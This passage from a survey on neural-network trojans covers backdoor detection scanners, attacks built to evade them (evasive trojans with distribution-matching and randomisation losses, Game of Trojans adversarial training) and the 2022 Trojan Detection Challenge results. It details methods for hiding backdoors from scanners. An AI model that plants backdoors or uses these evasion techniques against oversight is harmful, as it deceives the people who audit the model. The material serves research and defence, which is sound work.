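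Narrowing the trigger weakened the attack much more in *CLIP-Inspector*'s test on CLIP models. The average attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 64.1% on the classes used in training, and from 96.7% to 48.0% on other classes. The scanner still found eight of the ten backdoored models. In the other two, the trigger it recovered worked on only about 31% of images, below the 50% it requires to flag a model.

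The scanner's triggers often worked better than the attacker's. On ImageNet, the scanner's trigger succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the attacker's. The near-misses had weakened the attacker's trigger but left other triggers that worked.

*CLIP-Inspector* concludes that any adaptation against the scanner must harm the attack. Zhu and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, since their narrowed backdoors kept high success rates. The CLIP attacker had less freedom, which may explain the difference. The trigger was a faint change to the image, and the attack altered only the model's learned prompts, not the whole network.

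### The distance between the clean task and the backdoor task

The effective radius describes a backdoor in terms of gradient search. Tang, Wang and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington asked more generally what makes a backdoored network different enough from a clean one to detect. They first set out their analysis in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), and Reese and colleagues include a later version in TrojAI's final report.

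The analysis treats a task as a probability distribution over pairs of an input and an output. The clean task consists of ordinary inputs with their correct outputs. The backdoor task adds triggered inputs with the attacker's output and makes everything else slightly less likely to compensate. The task distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tasks give to any set of pairs. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Four quantities control it:

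- Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it.
- β (beta) is how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoor task, relative to how often their untriggered originals occur in the clean task. It rises with the share of poisoned training data.
- κ (kappa) is how much rarer triggered inputs are than their originals in ordinary data. A white square in one exact corner hardly ever occurs by chance, so its κ is huge. A trigger made of a dog and a bicycle has a much smaller κ.
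- Δ (delta) is how much the two tasks' outputs differ on triggered inputs. It is lower if the backdoor only shifts the probabilities a little, or if the clean task would sometimes give the attacker's output anyway.

If triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoor task as in ordinary data, the distance satisfies

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B)

where Z is a scaling factor, usually close to 1, that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

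For example, if a network has ten equally common classes and a trigger sends inputs from the other nine to the target class, Pr(B) is 0.9. If β is 0.1 and κ is a million, both bounds are about 0.083. If the trigger works on only one source class, Pr(B) falls to 0.1 and the distance to about 0.01.

Suppose the trigger works on all nine classes again but is common, with a κ of 20. If Δ is still 1, the distance is 0.086, so making the trigger look ordinary has not helped the attacker. The distance can drop only if Δ also falls, for example to 0.5, which would put the distance between 0.064 and 0.086. An attacker therefore has to make both the inputs and the outputs look normal. Tang and colleagues found that existing attacks reduced the distance only slightly because they failed to do both at once.

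Trigger specificity affects the distance through Pr(B). Reese and colleagues explain that inputs with a slightly altered trigger also belong to B if they set off the backdoor, so a tolerant trigger increases Pr(B) and the distance. Planting a backdoor can also change the network's output on some inputs with no trigger, and these side effects increase β. Attacks that train trojaned networks to resemble clean ones often also include a loss for specificity.

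Tang and colleagues built an attack that trains a backdoored network to stay within a chosen distance of a clean one. They report that it evaded detection better than five existing attacks in tests with six detectors on four datasets. A small distance doesn't guarantee evasion, because it measures the difference between the two networks' intended tasks. A scanner can inspect weights and gradients, which can differ even between networks that compute nearly the same task.

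### ODSCAN: searching only among polygons

Object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in a picture, are well suited to specific triggers. Cheng, Shen and colleagues explain in *ODSCAN* that attackers mostly use patches on these models, because a real scene is hard to alter as a whole. They add that training a model to ignore near-misses easily makes a patch trigger specific. Several recent attacks on object detectors use this kind of training.

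On a 32 × 32 area, the Neural Cleanse mask has 1,024 values, so the search can spread faint colour over the area without forming a sharp outline. The slides that accompany *ODSCAN* give triangles as an example of a shape this mask can't handle. ODSCAN instead requires the mask to be a polygon and optimises the positions of its corners, which takes eight numbers for a shape with four corners. A differentiable function turns these positions into a mask, so gradient descent can move the corners. The loss still slopes towards the true trigger only within a narrow region, but the search has far fewer wrong masks to settle on.

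The scanner also has to determine what the backdoor does. A trigger can make an object disappear, make one appear, change its label or move its box, and SSD, a common object detector, considers 8,732 candidate boxes per image. ODSCAN first stamps random patches near objects and keeps the five pairs of classes that react most. It then optimises a trigger against all the nearby boxes for a few steps and continues with the boxes that have become most confident in the target. Cheng and colleagues report that existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while ODSCAN took about seven minutes.

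On 304 clean and 290 trojaned detectors from the two TrojAI rounds on object detection, ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. In the harder round, its AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the runner-up and 0.694 for the best weight-analysis method.

### Why the scores overlap

Even with the polygon search, the recovered version of a specific trigger often works on only 50% to 70% of images because it is not an exact copy. Natural patches in clean detectors can also succeed more than 50% of the time. A scanner that scores models by the success rate of the best patch it finds can therefore give a clean model and a trojaned one the same score.

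In an invented example, the best patches found for five clean models work on 30%, 45%, 55%, 58% and 62% of images, and those for five trojaned models work on 52%, 60%, 66%, 70% and 98%. A threshold of 50% catches all the trojaned models but wrongly flags three clean ones. A threshold of 65% flags no clean models but misses two trojaned ones. If the triggers had been less specific, the search would have recovered them almost perfectly, and most trojaned models would have scored above 90%. Any threshold between the two groups would then have worked.

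ODSCAN therefore also measures the model's confidence in the boxes that the patch changes. This helps only if planted triggers produce more confident mistakes than natural patches do. An attacker could try to keep that confidence low, but this would weaken the backdoor.

ODSCAN did much worse in a later test by competitors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) introduces DistScan, which looks for changes in the predictions a detector makes before discarding overlapping boxes. On three kinds of attack that the paper calls scene-level, ODSCAN's accuracy was 50% in every setting, the same as guessing. On 360 more models in 18 new settings, including newer detector designs and attacks from BadDet, a family that Cheng and colleagues had also tested, ODSCAN's mean AUROC was 0.58 and DistScan's was 0.87.

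## Making trojaned models resemble clean ones

Tang and colleagues' attack kept a backdoored network within a chosen distance of a clean one and did not target a particular scanner. In the ideal version of this attack, a trojaned network would differ from clean networks only in its response to the exact trigger, so a defender without the trigger would have no difference to measure. Researchers have tried to reach this ideal in two ways, by penalising the network's distance from a clean one and by training it against a detector that is repeatedly retrained.

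### Evasive trojans

*论文阅读笔记——How Hard Is Trojan Detection In Dnns*, a reading note in Chinese, describes a method that Mazeika and colleagues submitted to the ICLR 2023 machine learning conference. The attacker, who controls the whole training process, trains a clean network g and then uses it as the starting point for a trojaned network f. The second stage minimises

ℓ_task + ℓ_trojan + ℓ_evasion

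The first two terms are the errors on ordinary and triggered images. In detector-aware training, the third term would measure the same thing as a known scanner. Here it consists of three penalties that compare f with g: distribution matching, specificity and randomisation.

Distribution matching uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two populations are. Each member of one population is paired with a member of the other, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between partners that any pairing can give. Suppose a single number described each network, with clean networks at 1, 2 and 3 and trojaned ones at 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.1, which comes from pairing each trojaned network with its nearest clean one. Pairing 1.1 with 3 and 3.1 with 1 instead would give an average of about 1.4.

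Searching all pairings of real networks during training is infeasible, and Mazeika and colleagues thought a loss based on a discriminator network would take too much computation. Instead, they pair each trojaned network with the clean network it started from. Their loss penalises the difference between f and g in their parameters and in their logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Reviewers complained that the paper did not explain how this approximates the smallest average distance over all pairings. The average distance under any fixed pairing is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, so bringing the partners closer limits how far apart the two populations can be, even if a better pairing exists.

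Mazeika and colleagues' specificity loss trains the trojaned network f to respond to images with unintended triggers as the clean network g does, mistakes included. WaNet's noise mode instead trained the network to give the true label to images with a slightly wrong trigger. Mazeika and colleagues point out that clean networks don't always do this, because a strange patch can confuse them too. A detector could therefore notice a trojaned network that ignored every wrong patch, because it would be unusually steady.

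Without this loss, a trojan can lower the entropy measured by Spec, one of their own detectors. Spec stamps random triggers on images, averages the network's class probabilities and computes the entropy of the average, which is high when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. For a ten-class network, the entropy is about 2.3 if the network ignores the random triggers and about 1.7 if the triggers push half of the images to one target label.

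With distribution matching, the trojaned networks stayed close to their clean partners but all moved in a similar direction, so a simple classifier using summary statistics of the parameters could easily detect them. Randomisation fixes this problem.

An invented example shows how small shifts can add up. A defender reads 1,000 independent statistics from each network, and each varies among clean networks with a standard deviation of 1. Planting a trojan raises every statistic by 0.1. A single statistic is nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.53, but the sum of all 1,000 is 100 higher in trojaned networks and has a standard deviation of about 32, so its AUROC is 0.99. If the trojan instead moved each statistic up or down by 0.1, with directions chosen at random for each network, the sum would be no better than guessing. The sum of the squares would still have an AUROC of about 0.56, because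 the shifts make the statistics slightly more spread out.

The randomisation loss therefore encourages the change in each network's summary statistics to follow a random direction, chosen separately for that network before training. The loss applies to summary statistics because constraining every parameter would restrict training too much.

### A defender who has seen the attack

Mazeika and colleagues give the defender a training set of clean networks and evasive trojans, along with the distribution from which the attacker draws triggers. Real defenders rarely have examples of the attack they face. But without such examples, a detector might fail only because it was trained on other kinds of attack, as Universal Litmus Patterns may have done with DFST. If a detector trained on evasive trojans still fails, the attack doesn't depend on secrecy. The defender does not get the clean network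 the attacker started from, which would make detection easy.

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and traffic signs. For each dataset, Mazeika and colleagues prepared 250 clean networks and 250 for trojan attacks, and they trained more than 6,000 networks in all. The triggers were either patches or patterns blended into the whole image. Six detectors tried to separate the networks:

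- Acc looks only at accuracy on ordinary images.
- Spec measures the entropy under random triggers.
- Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD work as described earlier.
- Param is the classifier that reads summary statistics of the parameters.

The evasive trojans had about the same accuracy and attack success rate as ordinary ones, but the detectors had more trouble finding them overall. Surprisingly, Neural Cleanse detected ordinary trojans with blended triggers very well, even though it assumes the trigger is a small patch.

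The detectors also had to identify the target label and reconstruct the trigger's mask. Neural Cleanse identified the label almost perfectly for ordinary trojans but did little better than guessing for evasive ones, so a defender who correctly rejects an evasive network might still not know which label the attack targets. The score for masks was intersection over union, the area that the real and recovered masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Two 4 × 4 squares that overlap by half share 8 pixels and cover 24, so they score 0.33. Neural Cleanse and ABS each scored about the same on both kinds of trojan, while MNTD and Param scored lower on the evasive ones. Mazeika and colleagues hadn't designed their losses to make the label or mask harder to reverse-engineer.

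Reviewers objected that the paper compared evasive trojans only with ordinary patch and blended attacks, which researchers already knew how to detect, and not with other attacks built for evasion. They also found the detectors out of date. One reviewer noticed that ordinary trojans evaded Param better than evasive ones did in some of the results, even though randomisation is meant specifically to defeat such a detector, and that the paper did not explain why. The tests also left out fine-tuning and pruning, which a user might apply to a downloaded network anyway, according to the reading note.

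### Game of Trojans: attacker and detector retrain in turns

Another method, which takes more compute, puts a detector inside the training loop. In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022) proposed a game in which a trojaned network and a detector improve against each other. Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) extended it in a paper with the same main title. Bo Li, who helped build MNTD, worked on both papers, and Xiaojun Xu, first author of the MNTD paper, worked on the second.

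The detector h receives a network's output z on a random input and estimates the probability that it came from a clean network. Let z_C be an output of a clean network and z_T an output of the trojaned one. The two sides play for the value

E[log h(z_C)] + E[log(1 − h(z_T))] + ℓ_backdoor + ℓ_main

where E stands for the average over random inputs. The detector adjusts its parameters to make this as large as possible, which means giving clean outputs a probability near 1 and trojaned outputs a probability near 0. The attacker adjusts the trojaned network to make it as small as possible, which means fooling the detector while keeping both errors low. They take turns, with the attacker simulating both sides before releasing the network. Tan and Shokri's discriminator worked similarly but compared clean and triggered images inside one network, whereas this detector compares whole networks.

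Sahabandu and colleagues prove that the attacker wins at the optimum. If q_C and q_T are the probabilities of an output under the clean and trojaned networks, the best possible detector for a given trojaned network is

h(z) = q_C(z) / (q_C(z) + q_T(z))

If an output is three times as common in the trojaned network as in the clean one, h is 0.25. Substituting this detector into the detection terms gives a measure of how much the two distributions differ. This measure is smallest when the distributions are identical, in which case h is 0.5 for every output and the detector does no better than chance.

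The proof minimises only the detection terms and omits the two error terms, which also depend on the trojaned network. The result therefore holds for the full objective only if a network can match the clean outputs and classify well while keeping its backdoor. Sahabandu and colleagues argue that it can, because networks have far more parameters than they need. *On the Existence of a Trojaned Twin Model* partly supports this by proving that, under mild assumptions, a trojaned model very close to the clean one exists, though the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

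The theorem also covers only outputs on random noise. Random noise almost never produces a real image carrying a trigger, so two networks can match perfectly on noise and still differ on the inputs that matter to the attacker. The theorem doesn't cover Neural Cleanse, which searches for patches on real images, or Param, which reads the parameters.

### What happened over 20 rounds

Sahabandu and colleagues ran the game for 20 rounds against MNTD on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SpeechCommand, a set of one-second recordings of spoken words. The table gives MNTD's AUROC for patch triggers, then for blended ones. "Attacker last" means the detector from the previous round classifies the newly trained networks, and "detector last" means it retrains on them first.

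| Dataset | Ordinary trojans | Attacker last | Detector last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| SpeechCommand | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.28 / 0.75 |

MNTD fails completely when the attacker moves last. The original MNTD detector, trained before the game began, also had an AUROC of 0 in five of the eight cases and at most 0.19 in the others. MNTD's AUROC stayed below 0.10 when the attacker poisoned from 5% to 50% of the training data.

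If the outputs were indistinguishable, as the theorem predicts, the AUROC would be 0.5, not 0. A score of 0 means that every trojaned network scored as cleaner than every clean one, so reversing the detector's verdicts would separate the two groups perfectly. The attacker had pushed the trojaned networks' outputs past those of the clean networks, as measured by that particular detector. After retraining on the new networks, the detector could again separate most of them from clean ones. Its AUROC exceeded 0.75 in six of the eight cases, and reversing the verdicts would turn the 0.28 for patches on SpeechCommand into 0.72.

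After 20 rounds, the game was still oscillating and had not reached the equilibrium the proof describes. The 2022 paper's claim that the trojaned network "evades detection with probability one" does not hold for a detector that retrains last. Sahabandu and colleagues count the last column as another success for the attacker because detection is well below its level for ordinary trojans. That is fair, but a detector that scores 0.88 on CIFAR-10 would still be useful to a defender.

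Evading detection also reduced the models' accuracy. The drop was at most 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, but accuracy fell from about 48% to between 43% and 45% on CIFAR-100, and from 83% to about 75% on SpeechCommand. The attack success rate for blended triggers fell from 96.0% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10. These were small networks, and even ordinary trojaned ones reached only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the loss for a modern network is uncertain. The 20 rounds, including the shadow models, took between 46 and 78 hours of training per task.

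### Is the attack independent of the detector?

Sahabandu and colleagues also tested the attack on Neural Cleanse, TABOR and STRIP, and concluded that its success is "largely agnostic to the detection mechanism". They used STRIP, which checks single inputs, as a model-level detector. The table gives the AUROC for patch triggers, first for ordinary trojans and then for the attack.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | STRIP |
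|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 → 0.56 | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.84 → 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.56 | 0.83 → 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.41 |
| SpeechCommand | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.22 |

Every score fell, and the results for blended triggers were similar. However, the researchers also switched to an all-to-all backdoor for this test, because they knew that these detectors were not designed for it. Xu and colleagues had already listed all-to-all backdoors among those that Neural Cleanse and STRIP cannot detect. The entire drop could therefore come from the new goal rather than the game.

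Two more tests would help settle this. An all-to-all backdoor trained without the game would show how much the all-to-all goal achieves by itself, and an all-to-one backdoor trained with the game would show whether imitating clean outputs hides a trojan from Neural Cleanse. Sahabandu and colleagues report neither. They acknowledge that they did not attack these three detectors through their gradients, which is why they did not expect scores near 0.

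The ordinary trojans are also a weak baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where Neural Cleanse scored only 0.57 to 0.63 and so had little detection ability to lose. Its drop on MNIST, from 0.88 to 0.56, is much more informative about evasion, although the changed goal is a problem there too. The results for these three detectors mostly confirm that all-to-all backdoors evade scanners that look for a single target.

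Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented the work as a three-page poster at a security conference, describing it as "work in progress" with preliminary results.

### Keeping part of the detector secret

The attacker's advantage depends on having a good copy of the detector. When Xu and colleagues designed MNTD, they assumed a strong attacker who knows the whole detection pipeline, including the meta-classifier's parameters, and trains a trojaned network to get a clean verdict from it. This attacker can train against a fixed meta-classifier with gradient descent because the classifier's output is differentiable.

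To counter adaptive attacks, robust MNTD sets part of the detector at random at the time of the scan, then tunes the rest to work with the random part. The attacker may know the procedure but can't know the random values, and so can't train the network against the exact detector that will be used. Robust MNTD reached an AUROC of about 90% against adaptive attacks, but performed slightly worse than the fixed version on ordinary trojans. The defender also has to redo some of the training for a scan, whereas the fixed version needs only ten queries.

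In both this result and the "detector last" column, the attacker could not train against the detector in its final form, and the detector recovered much of its ability. This suggests that the attacks had learned to fool a particular meta-classifier and had left differences that another one could find. Randomisation protects the defender only while such differences remain. If the outputs of trojaned and clean networks followed the same distribution on every query, drawing a new meta-classifier would not help.

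The two results aren't directly comparable because the attacks differ. The Game of Trojans attacker trains against a sequence of detectors, and might do better against randomised MNTD than the attackers Xu and colleagues tested. That attacker could also account for the randomisation by training against many random draws of the detector at once.

### Transfer to unseen detectors

An attack transfers to an unseen detector if networks trained without using that detector still evade it. This matters because the defender can use detectors developed after the attacker has released the model.

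A convincing test would finalize the trojaned networks before choosing the detectors. The detectors should rely on different signals, because a network that evades ten versions of trigger inversion may still be caught by a detector that reads weights. Each should also detect ordinary trojans well in the same setting. Otherwise, its failure on the new attack isn't evidence that the attack works. At least some should be trained on examples of the attack. The attack should be judged by the best detector's score, not the average, because the defender needs only one method that works.

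When judging how well an attack evades detection, the variety of detectors it was tested against matters more than their number. *LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack against 13 defences. The attack divides inputs into groups with different triggers, so there is no universal trigger, though many scanners assume there is one. A method that doesn't look for a universal trigger would be a harder test of this attack than one more method that does.

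Mazeika and colleagues met several of these conditions. They gave the defender examples, reported the highest AUROC among the six detectors as well as the average, and included detectors based on outputs, inner neurons, recovered triggers and parameters. The evasion loss doesn't include the scores from Neural Cleanse, ABS or MNTD, so the results for these three are evidence of transfer. The results for Spec and Param are weaker evidence, because the specificity and randomisation losses address the weaknesses that those two detectors exploit. The researchers also chose all six detectors themselves, and another detector might find a difference that none of the three losses removes.

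Distribution matching compares only parameters and final logits, so a defender might still find differences in the network's inner layers. One reviewer asked what would happen if the defender examined the second-to-last layer. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary network, offers only a loose parallel because the detectors it studies examine inputs, not whole models. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* reports that altered inputs that look normal at one layer may not look normal at others, so its attack covers all layers simultaneously. An attacker could add the inner layers to the matching loss, but each addition constrains the backdoor further.

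Game of Trojans provides less evidence of transfer. Its attack evaded the version of the MNTD detector that existed before the game started, which shows transfer between versions of one detector, but retraining MNTD on the new networks restored much of its performance. The tests on the other three detectors don't separate the effect of the game from that of the all-to-all goal.

The best way to test whether an attack transfers to new detectors is to have competitors build them after the attack is finished. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 came close to this. In one track, described in CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), entrants submitted trojaned networks, and the organisers ran several detectors on them alongside clean networks that the entrants had not seen. Mazeika and colleagues (2023) then used the winning method to train the trojans for a final round, in which participants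 competed to detect them.

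## The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran from July to November 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Attackers and defenders competed for $50,000 in prizes. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues write in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023) that they organised it because the evidence on how hard trojans are to detect was mixed. Recent scanners often had an AUROC above 90% on existing attacks, but a theoretical paper by Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that attackers could make trojans much harder to find. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries.

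### The tracks and the networks

The organisers trained 8,000 networks on four small-image datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. They left out language models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect trojans for them. Every backdoor was all-to-one with a random target label. The trigger was either a rectangle of random pixels, with a different size and position in each network, or a random pattern blended into the whole image. Except in the final round, they planted the trojans with a version of their own evasive method, which starts from a clean network and keeps the trojaned one close to it.

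The contest had five tracks:

- **Trojan Detection:** Entrants had to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. They received 1,000 labelled networks for training, and the organisers kept the labels of another 2,000 secret, half for validation and half for the final test.
- **Target Label Prediction:** Entrants received networks that they knew to be trojaned and had to name the target label.
- **Trigger Synthesis:** Entrants had to mark the pixels that a trojaned network's trigger patch covers.
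- **Evasive Trojans:** Entrants had to make trojaned networks that the organisers' detectors couldn't tell from clean ones.
- **Final Round:** Entrants had to detect trojans made with one of the best methods from the Evasive Trojans track.

According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, teams could use the complete image datasets, which is far more clean data than a defender has in most threat models. They could not train more networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power.

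Days after the contest opened, a participant found a loophole in the Detection Track's validation networks. *Addition to the competition rules*, which Mantas Mazeika posted for the organisers (mmazeika, 2022), then banned features that are "clearly loopholes". One example is the counter that some network layers keep of how many training batches they have processed. A trojaned network made by training a clean one further could have a higher count. A detector that reads the counter might do well in the contest, but an attacker could defeat it by resetting the counter.

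The table gives the best three test scores in each track and the scores of the organisers' baselines. All numbers are percentages.

| Track | Measure | Best three entries | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection | AUROC | 99.98, 99.96, 99.5 | Neural Cleanse 73.7, MNTD 63.4, ABS 62.9 |
| Target Label Prediction | Accuracy | 98.6, 96.2, 95.5 | Neural Cleanse 55.7, ABS 41.6, MNTD 28.6 |
| Trigger Synthesis | Overlap with the true mask (IoU) | 28.4, 28.1, 11.1 | Neural Cleanse 6.6, MNTD 5.5 |
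| Evasive Trojans | Highest AUROC of three detectors (lower is better) | 49.3, 52.6, 54.2 | Evasive trojans 73.9, standard trojans 94.1 |
| Final Round | AUROC | 100.00, 100.00, 99.7 | Neural Cleanse 60.3, MNTD 49.8, ABS 49.0 |

A team from the trading company Exness won the Detection Track with an AUROC of 99.98. The test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which gives 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The team's detector ranked only about 50 of those pairs in the wrong order, while Neural Cleanse misranked about 66,000.

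The baselines may be weaker than the published scanners. In *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), Mazeika wrote that the organisers had made their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the contest's networks, and had not yet asked the original developers to check either.

### Two hundred networks that should look clean

In the Evasive Trojans track, entrants acted as attackers. They received 200 clean MNIST networks and 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target label, and trained one trojaned network for each specification. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks*, the server rejected any entry with an average attack success rate below 97%, so entrants could not win with weak backdoors. The organisers limited the track to small networks partly to avoid creating harmful trojans in advanced models.

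The server ran three detectors on each entry. The accuracy detector and the specificity detector, which checks how a network responds to random triggers, came from the evasive trojans paper. The third was MNTD. The server divided the entrant's 200 networks into five groups, trained MNTD on four of them along with clean networks, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group, so MNTD had 160 examples of the attack to learn from each time. The entry's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score won.

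Entrants also had plenty of practice against these detectors. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022) had a leaderboard and allowed five submissions a day for about three months. The final test used different clean networks and allowed five submissions in total.

Standard trojans scored 94.1 on this test. The organisers' evasive trojans, trained without the randomisation loss, scored 73.9. The best entries were from Di Tang (49.3) and the teams NJUST (52.6) and HRI (54.2). With 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, the AUROC of a detector that only guesses typically varies by about three points around 50. None of the three scores is clearly different from guessing, and the order of the winners may be due to chance.

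MNTD's failure is surprising because in Game of Trojans it recovered much of its ability after retraining on the attacker's latest networks. In the challenge it also trained on the attacker's networks, but did no better than chance against the winning entries. The organisers believe that nobody had completely evaded MNTD under these conditions before. However, this happened only on MNIST, and a meta-classifier trained on thousands of examples instead of 160 might have found a difference.

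### Why a score below 50 is not better

The organisers did not foresee a flaw in their scoring rule, which rewarded attackers for pushing a detector's AUROC below 50. The best possible result for an attacker is 50. As in Game of Trojans, an AUROC far below 50 doesn't mean that trojans are well hidden, because a defender can reverse the detector's scores.

In an invented example, all three detectors have an AUROC of 50 on one entry. On another entry, the accuracy detector has 10, the specificity detector has 20 and MNTD has 49. The second entry wins because its highest AUROC is 49, compared with 50 for the first. But a defender who reverses the accuracy detector's scores would have an AUROC of 90 against the second entry and could still only guess on the first.

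Random variation made the incentive stronger. If three detectors all perform at chance level and their errors are independent, the highest of their AUROCs will average about 52.4 with this many networks. An entrant who pushes two of the AUROCs far below 50 only has to keep the third one low.

The accuracy and specificity detectors were easy to mislead because they follow fixed rules. If low accuracy counts as suspicious, an attacker can make the trojaned networks slightly more accurate than clean ones. Likewise, the specificity detector will rate a network as unusually clean if it reacts to random triggers less than clean networks do. These methods don't work on MNTD, which trains on the submitted networks and can learn in which direction the trojaned ones differ.

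Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the two fixed detectors would detect the submitted trojans better than chance if the detectors' scores were reversed. The entries were therefore easier to detect than their scores suggest, at least for a defender who had a few examples of the attack and could see that the detectors had the order backwards. Mazeika and colleagues also report that all the winning methods still beat the baseline trojans after allowing for this, but they do not give the corrected scores. A better rule would count each detector's AUROC or 100 minus its AUROC, whichever is higher, so that 10 and 90 are equally bad for the attacker.

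### The final round

Under the contest's rules, the winning evasion method would supply the trojans for the final round, but the organisers used the second-placed method, from NJUST. They trained 1,000 new MNIST networks and put NJUST's trojans in 500 of them, half with patch triggers and half with blended triggers.

This time, the entrants had no labelled examples. Mazeika wrote in *Final Round Dataset* (2022) that the organisers wanted to evaluate entrants' existing detectors and see how a change of attack affected them. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022), teams had three days and five submissions, and the round was "not intended for developing new detectors".

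The published scanners did badly, with AUROCs of 60.3 for Neural Cleanse, 49.8 for MNTD and 49.0 for ABS, all significantly worse than on the organisers' own evasive trojans. But Di Tang and a team called IUB both scored 100.00, and Exness scored 99.7. Di Tang was therefore among the winners on both sides of the contest, although the networks in this round carried another team's trojans.

The most likely explanation is that the winning detectors examined the weights, which the attackers had no reason to disguise. All three detectors in the evasion track use only a network's outputs: its accuracy, its response to random triggers and its answers to MNTD's queries. The IUB team's detector is a classifier that works directly on the weights, and Exness had won the Detection Track mainly with simple statistics of each layer's weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to insert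 a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which they call good news for defenders.

This may be too optimistic, because the contest never rewarded attackers for hiding that mark. The randomisation loss in the evasive trojans paper targets classifiers like the one from Exness, but the organisers left it out of their baseline for the evasion track. Their description of the Detection Track training mentions the similarity and specificity losses but not randomisation, so Exness may have faced trojans without this protection. Pavel Pleskov of the Exness team co-wrote the evasive trojans paper.

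A harder evasion track would also score entries with a weight classifier, retrained on each entry as MNTD was. Attackers would then have to hide signs of the trojan in both the outputs and the weights, and the contest gives no evidence on whether they could.

### Finding the target but not the trigger

Identifying the target label was almost as easy as detecting the trojan. The HRI team identified it correctly for 98.6% of the test networks, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse.

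Finding the trigger was much harder. The score was again intersection over union (IoU), the share of the predicted and true masks' combined area that they have in common. HRI won this track as well, but with an average IoU of only 28.4%, equivalent to two patches of the same size sharing about 44% of their area. HRI still did much better than Neural Cleanse, which scored 6.6%, and MNTD, whose masks often missed the trigger entirely.

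A scanner can find a working trigger and still have a low IoU, because planting one trigger can accidentally create others. Mazeika and colleagues think this was less of a problem in the contest because they had trained the networks to behave normally when the trigger was wrong. But that training also makes the true trigger harder for a gradient search to find.

Someone who only wants to decide whether to use a downloaded network doesn't need to know the trigger. Knowing it is more useful for repairing the network or checking that an alarm is genuine. Anyone can test a recovered trigger by stamping it on some images and seeing whether the labels change, which isn't possible with only a suspicious score from a weight classifier.

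### What the winners had that a user lacks

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that an attack that evades existing detectors may still fail against new ones. The final round is good evidence for this. NJUST had months to tune its trojans against known detectors, yet other teams detected them perfectly or almost perfectly, using detectors built before those teams saw any labelled examples.

But the winners had advantages that most defenders lack. In the Detection Track, they trained on 250 labelled networks for each of the four tasks, with the same design and kind of trojan as the test networks. Someone who downloads a single model from a repository has no such training set. In the final round, detectors trained in the first round had to cope only with a new attack, because the task was still MNIST and the triggers and target labels came from the same distribution as before.

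Teams also had an advantage over a user with only one network, because they could compare many networks. The contest rules allowed them to use statistics of the whole test set, for example by sorting the networks into clusters. With 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned, two groups may be easy to see even if no single network looks suspicious.

Most of the winning teams also used different methods for different datasets and network designs, and Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well. In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), Pleskov says that his team developed three solutions to the detection task during the contest and ran all its experiments on one computer on his balcony. Detection therefore needed little hardware once the team had the labelled networks, which the organisers had trained.

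Later work on the same networks suggests that a detector's accuracy depends heavily on having suitable training examples. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a simple linear classifier on the weights of the contest's labelled networks and tested it on held-out networks. Its AUROC was 0.87 on MNIST, 0.90 on traffic signs and 1.0 on both CIFAR datasets. The method generally needed about 50 training networks of the same design. On a TrojAI round in which the test networks and triggers differed from those in training, its AUROC was 0.52, while a competitor using a form of trigger inversion reached 0.93.

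The challenge ran again the next year, with a separate *Trojan Detection Track (Large Model Subtrack)* (2023). The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) scored teams on how well they suppressed a model's backdoors while keeping the model useful.

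## Detecting trojans from the weights alone

The Exness and IUB teams did well in the 2022 challenge with weight analysis, which uses detectors that examine a network's parameters directly. The method needs no images or trigger search, and it works the same way on an image classifier, a language model or a malware detector. Most of the work comes beforehand, when the defender has to collect or train many labelled networks.

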